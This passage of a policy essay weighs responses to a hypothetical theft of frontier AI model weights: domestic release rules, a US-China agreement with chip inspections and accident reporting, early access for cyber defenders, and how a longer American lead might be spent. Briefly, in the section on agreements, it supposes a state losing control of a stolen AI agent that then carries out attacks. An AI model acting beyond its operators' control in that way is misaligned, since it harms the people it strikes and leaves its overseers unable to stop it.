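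Passing any of this will be hard. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the September plan, and Washington dismissed it as a hoax, according to Parekh. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a federal law would still need President Trump's signature. Amodei wants any such law to let states set stricter rules. States can also set their own rules without waiting for Congress.

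Domestic rules have no direct effect on a stolen copy, but they would still prevent American companies from using the theft as an excuse to race one another. A government agency may also know more than the developer about whether a foreign state can run the model, and it has no sales to gain from an early release. But the agency would face pressure from the military to waive the rules, and its officials might overestimate the threat as readily as a company would.

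### Agreements between countries

If domestic rules slow AI for longer than a country's lead lasts, another country will pull ahead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead will last, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without the United States losing.

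Amodei opposes such a pause, though he too wants coordination with China. His position avoids giving up a lead for a deal that may never happen. Lifland's position would make an American offer more credible, especially to Chinese officials who suspect that talk of safety is a way to hold China back.

An agreement could cap the computing power used in a training run and ban certain research. Inspectors would keep a register of AI chips and check what large data centres were doing. Countries would still have access to existing AI models and their benefits. However, progress in medicine and science would be slower, and companies and armies would find the inspections intrusive.

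Inspectors could detect a secret attempt to train a leading model much more easily than the use of a stolen copy. Suppose a country has a million H100s and inspectors account for 99.9% of them. The missing 1,000 are far too few to train such a model in a reasonable time, but they could run 31 instances of Kimi K3 at 32 chips each. An agreement reached after a theft could therefore limit how far a state scaled up a copy or built on it, but couldn't rule out a small hacking operation that used the copy.

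It could also require governments to report accidents. That wouldn't reveal the copy either, but a state that lost control of a stolen agent would have a channel for warning others before they traced the attack. The planned hotline between the United States and China might serve this purpose, if a government were willing to use it in such embarrassing circumstances.

### Giving defenders a head start

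A developer can let selected defenders use a model before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Defenders can then fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model, and outsiders have fewer opportunities to distil it. The company gives up sales in the meantime. It also has to choose who gets access, and a small hospital or a government in Africa may be among the last to get it.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that sceptics saw Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy, coming as the company prepared to sell shares. Whatever the company's motives, the Firefox fixes are good evidence that early access helped defenders. A more serious worry is that each partner is another possible source of a leak. Most partners only send requests to the developer's servers, but the Mistral model that leaked in 2024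 came from an early customer that had the weights.

This measure becomes more urgent after a theft. If the thief and the defenders have the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the defenders may find them first if they have more chips and access to the source code. The measure lets the developer respond to a copy without releasing the model to everybody. It works much less well for biological weapons, because vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than software updates.

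### What a longer lead would be used for

The usual objection to any slowdown is that China would use the time to catch up. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Lifland estimates that the proposed legal waiting period would use up about two months, or between a sixth and a third of that lead, which seems acceptable. If a theft had already cut the lead to two months, the waiting period would use up all of it, and Congress would probably face strong pressure to suspend the rule.

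When the leader slows down, its followers also have less to copy, and in Gan's simulations the follower took longer to catch up as a result. The objection is therefore strongest against a long pause by one country, and weaker against a delay of a few weeks or months.

Other critics worry, conversely, that companies would use a longer lead to go faster. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while trying to set an example of safety, and that both efforts lead competitors to do the same. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

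The simple race model assumes that the leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing, so it can't show whether a real developer would use a larger lead to be more careful. If a company doesn't want to be that careful, security and export controls may only make the race easier for it to win. Anthropic's preferred American lead of 12 to 24 months would be more useful if the law required every developer to spend part of it on safety work.
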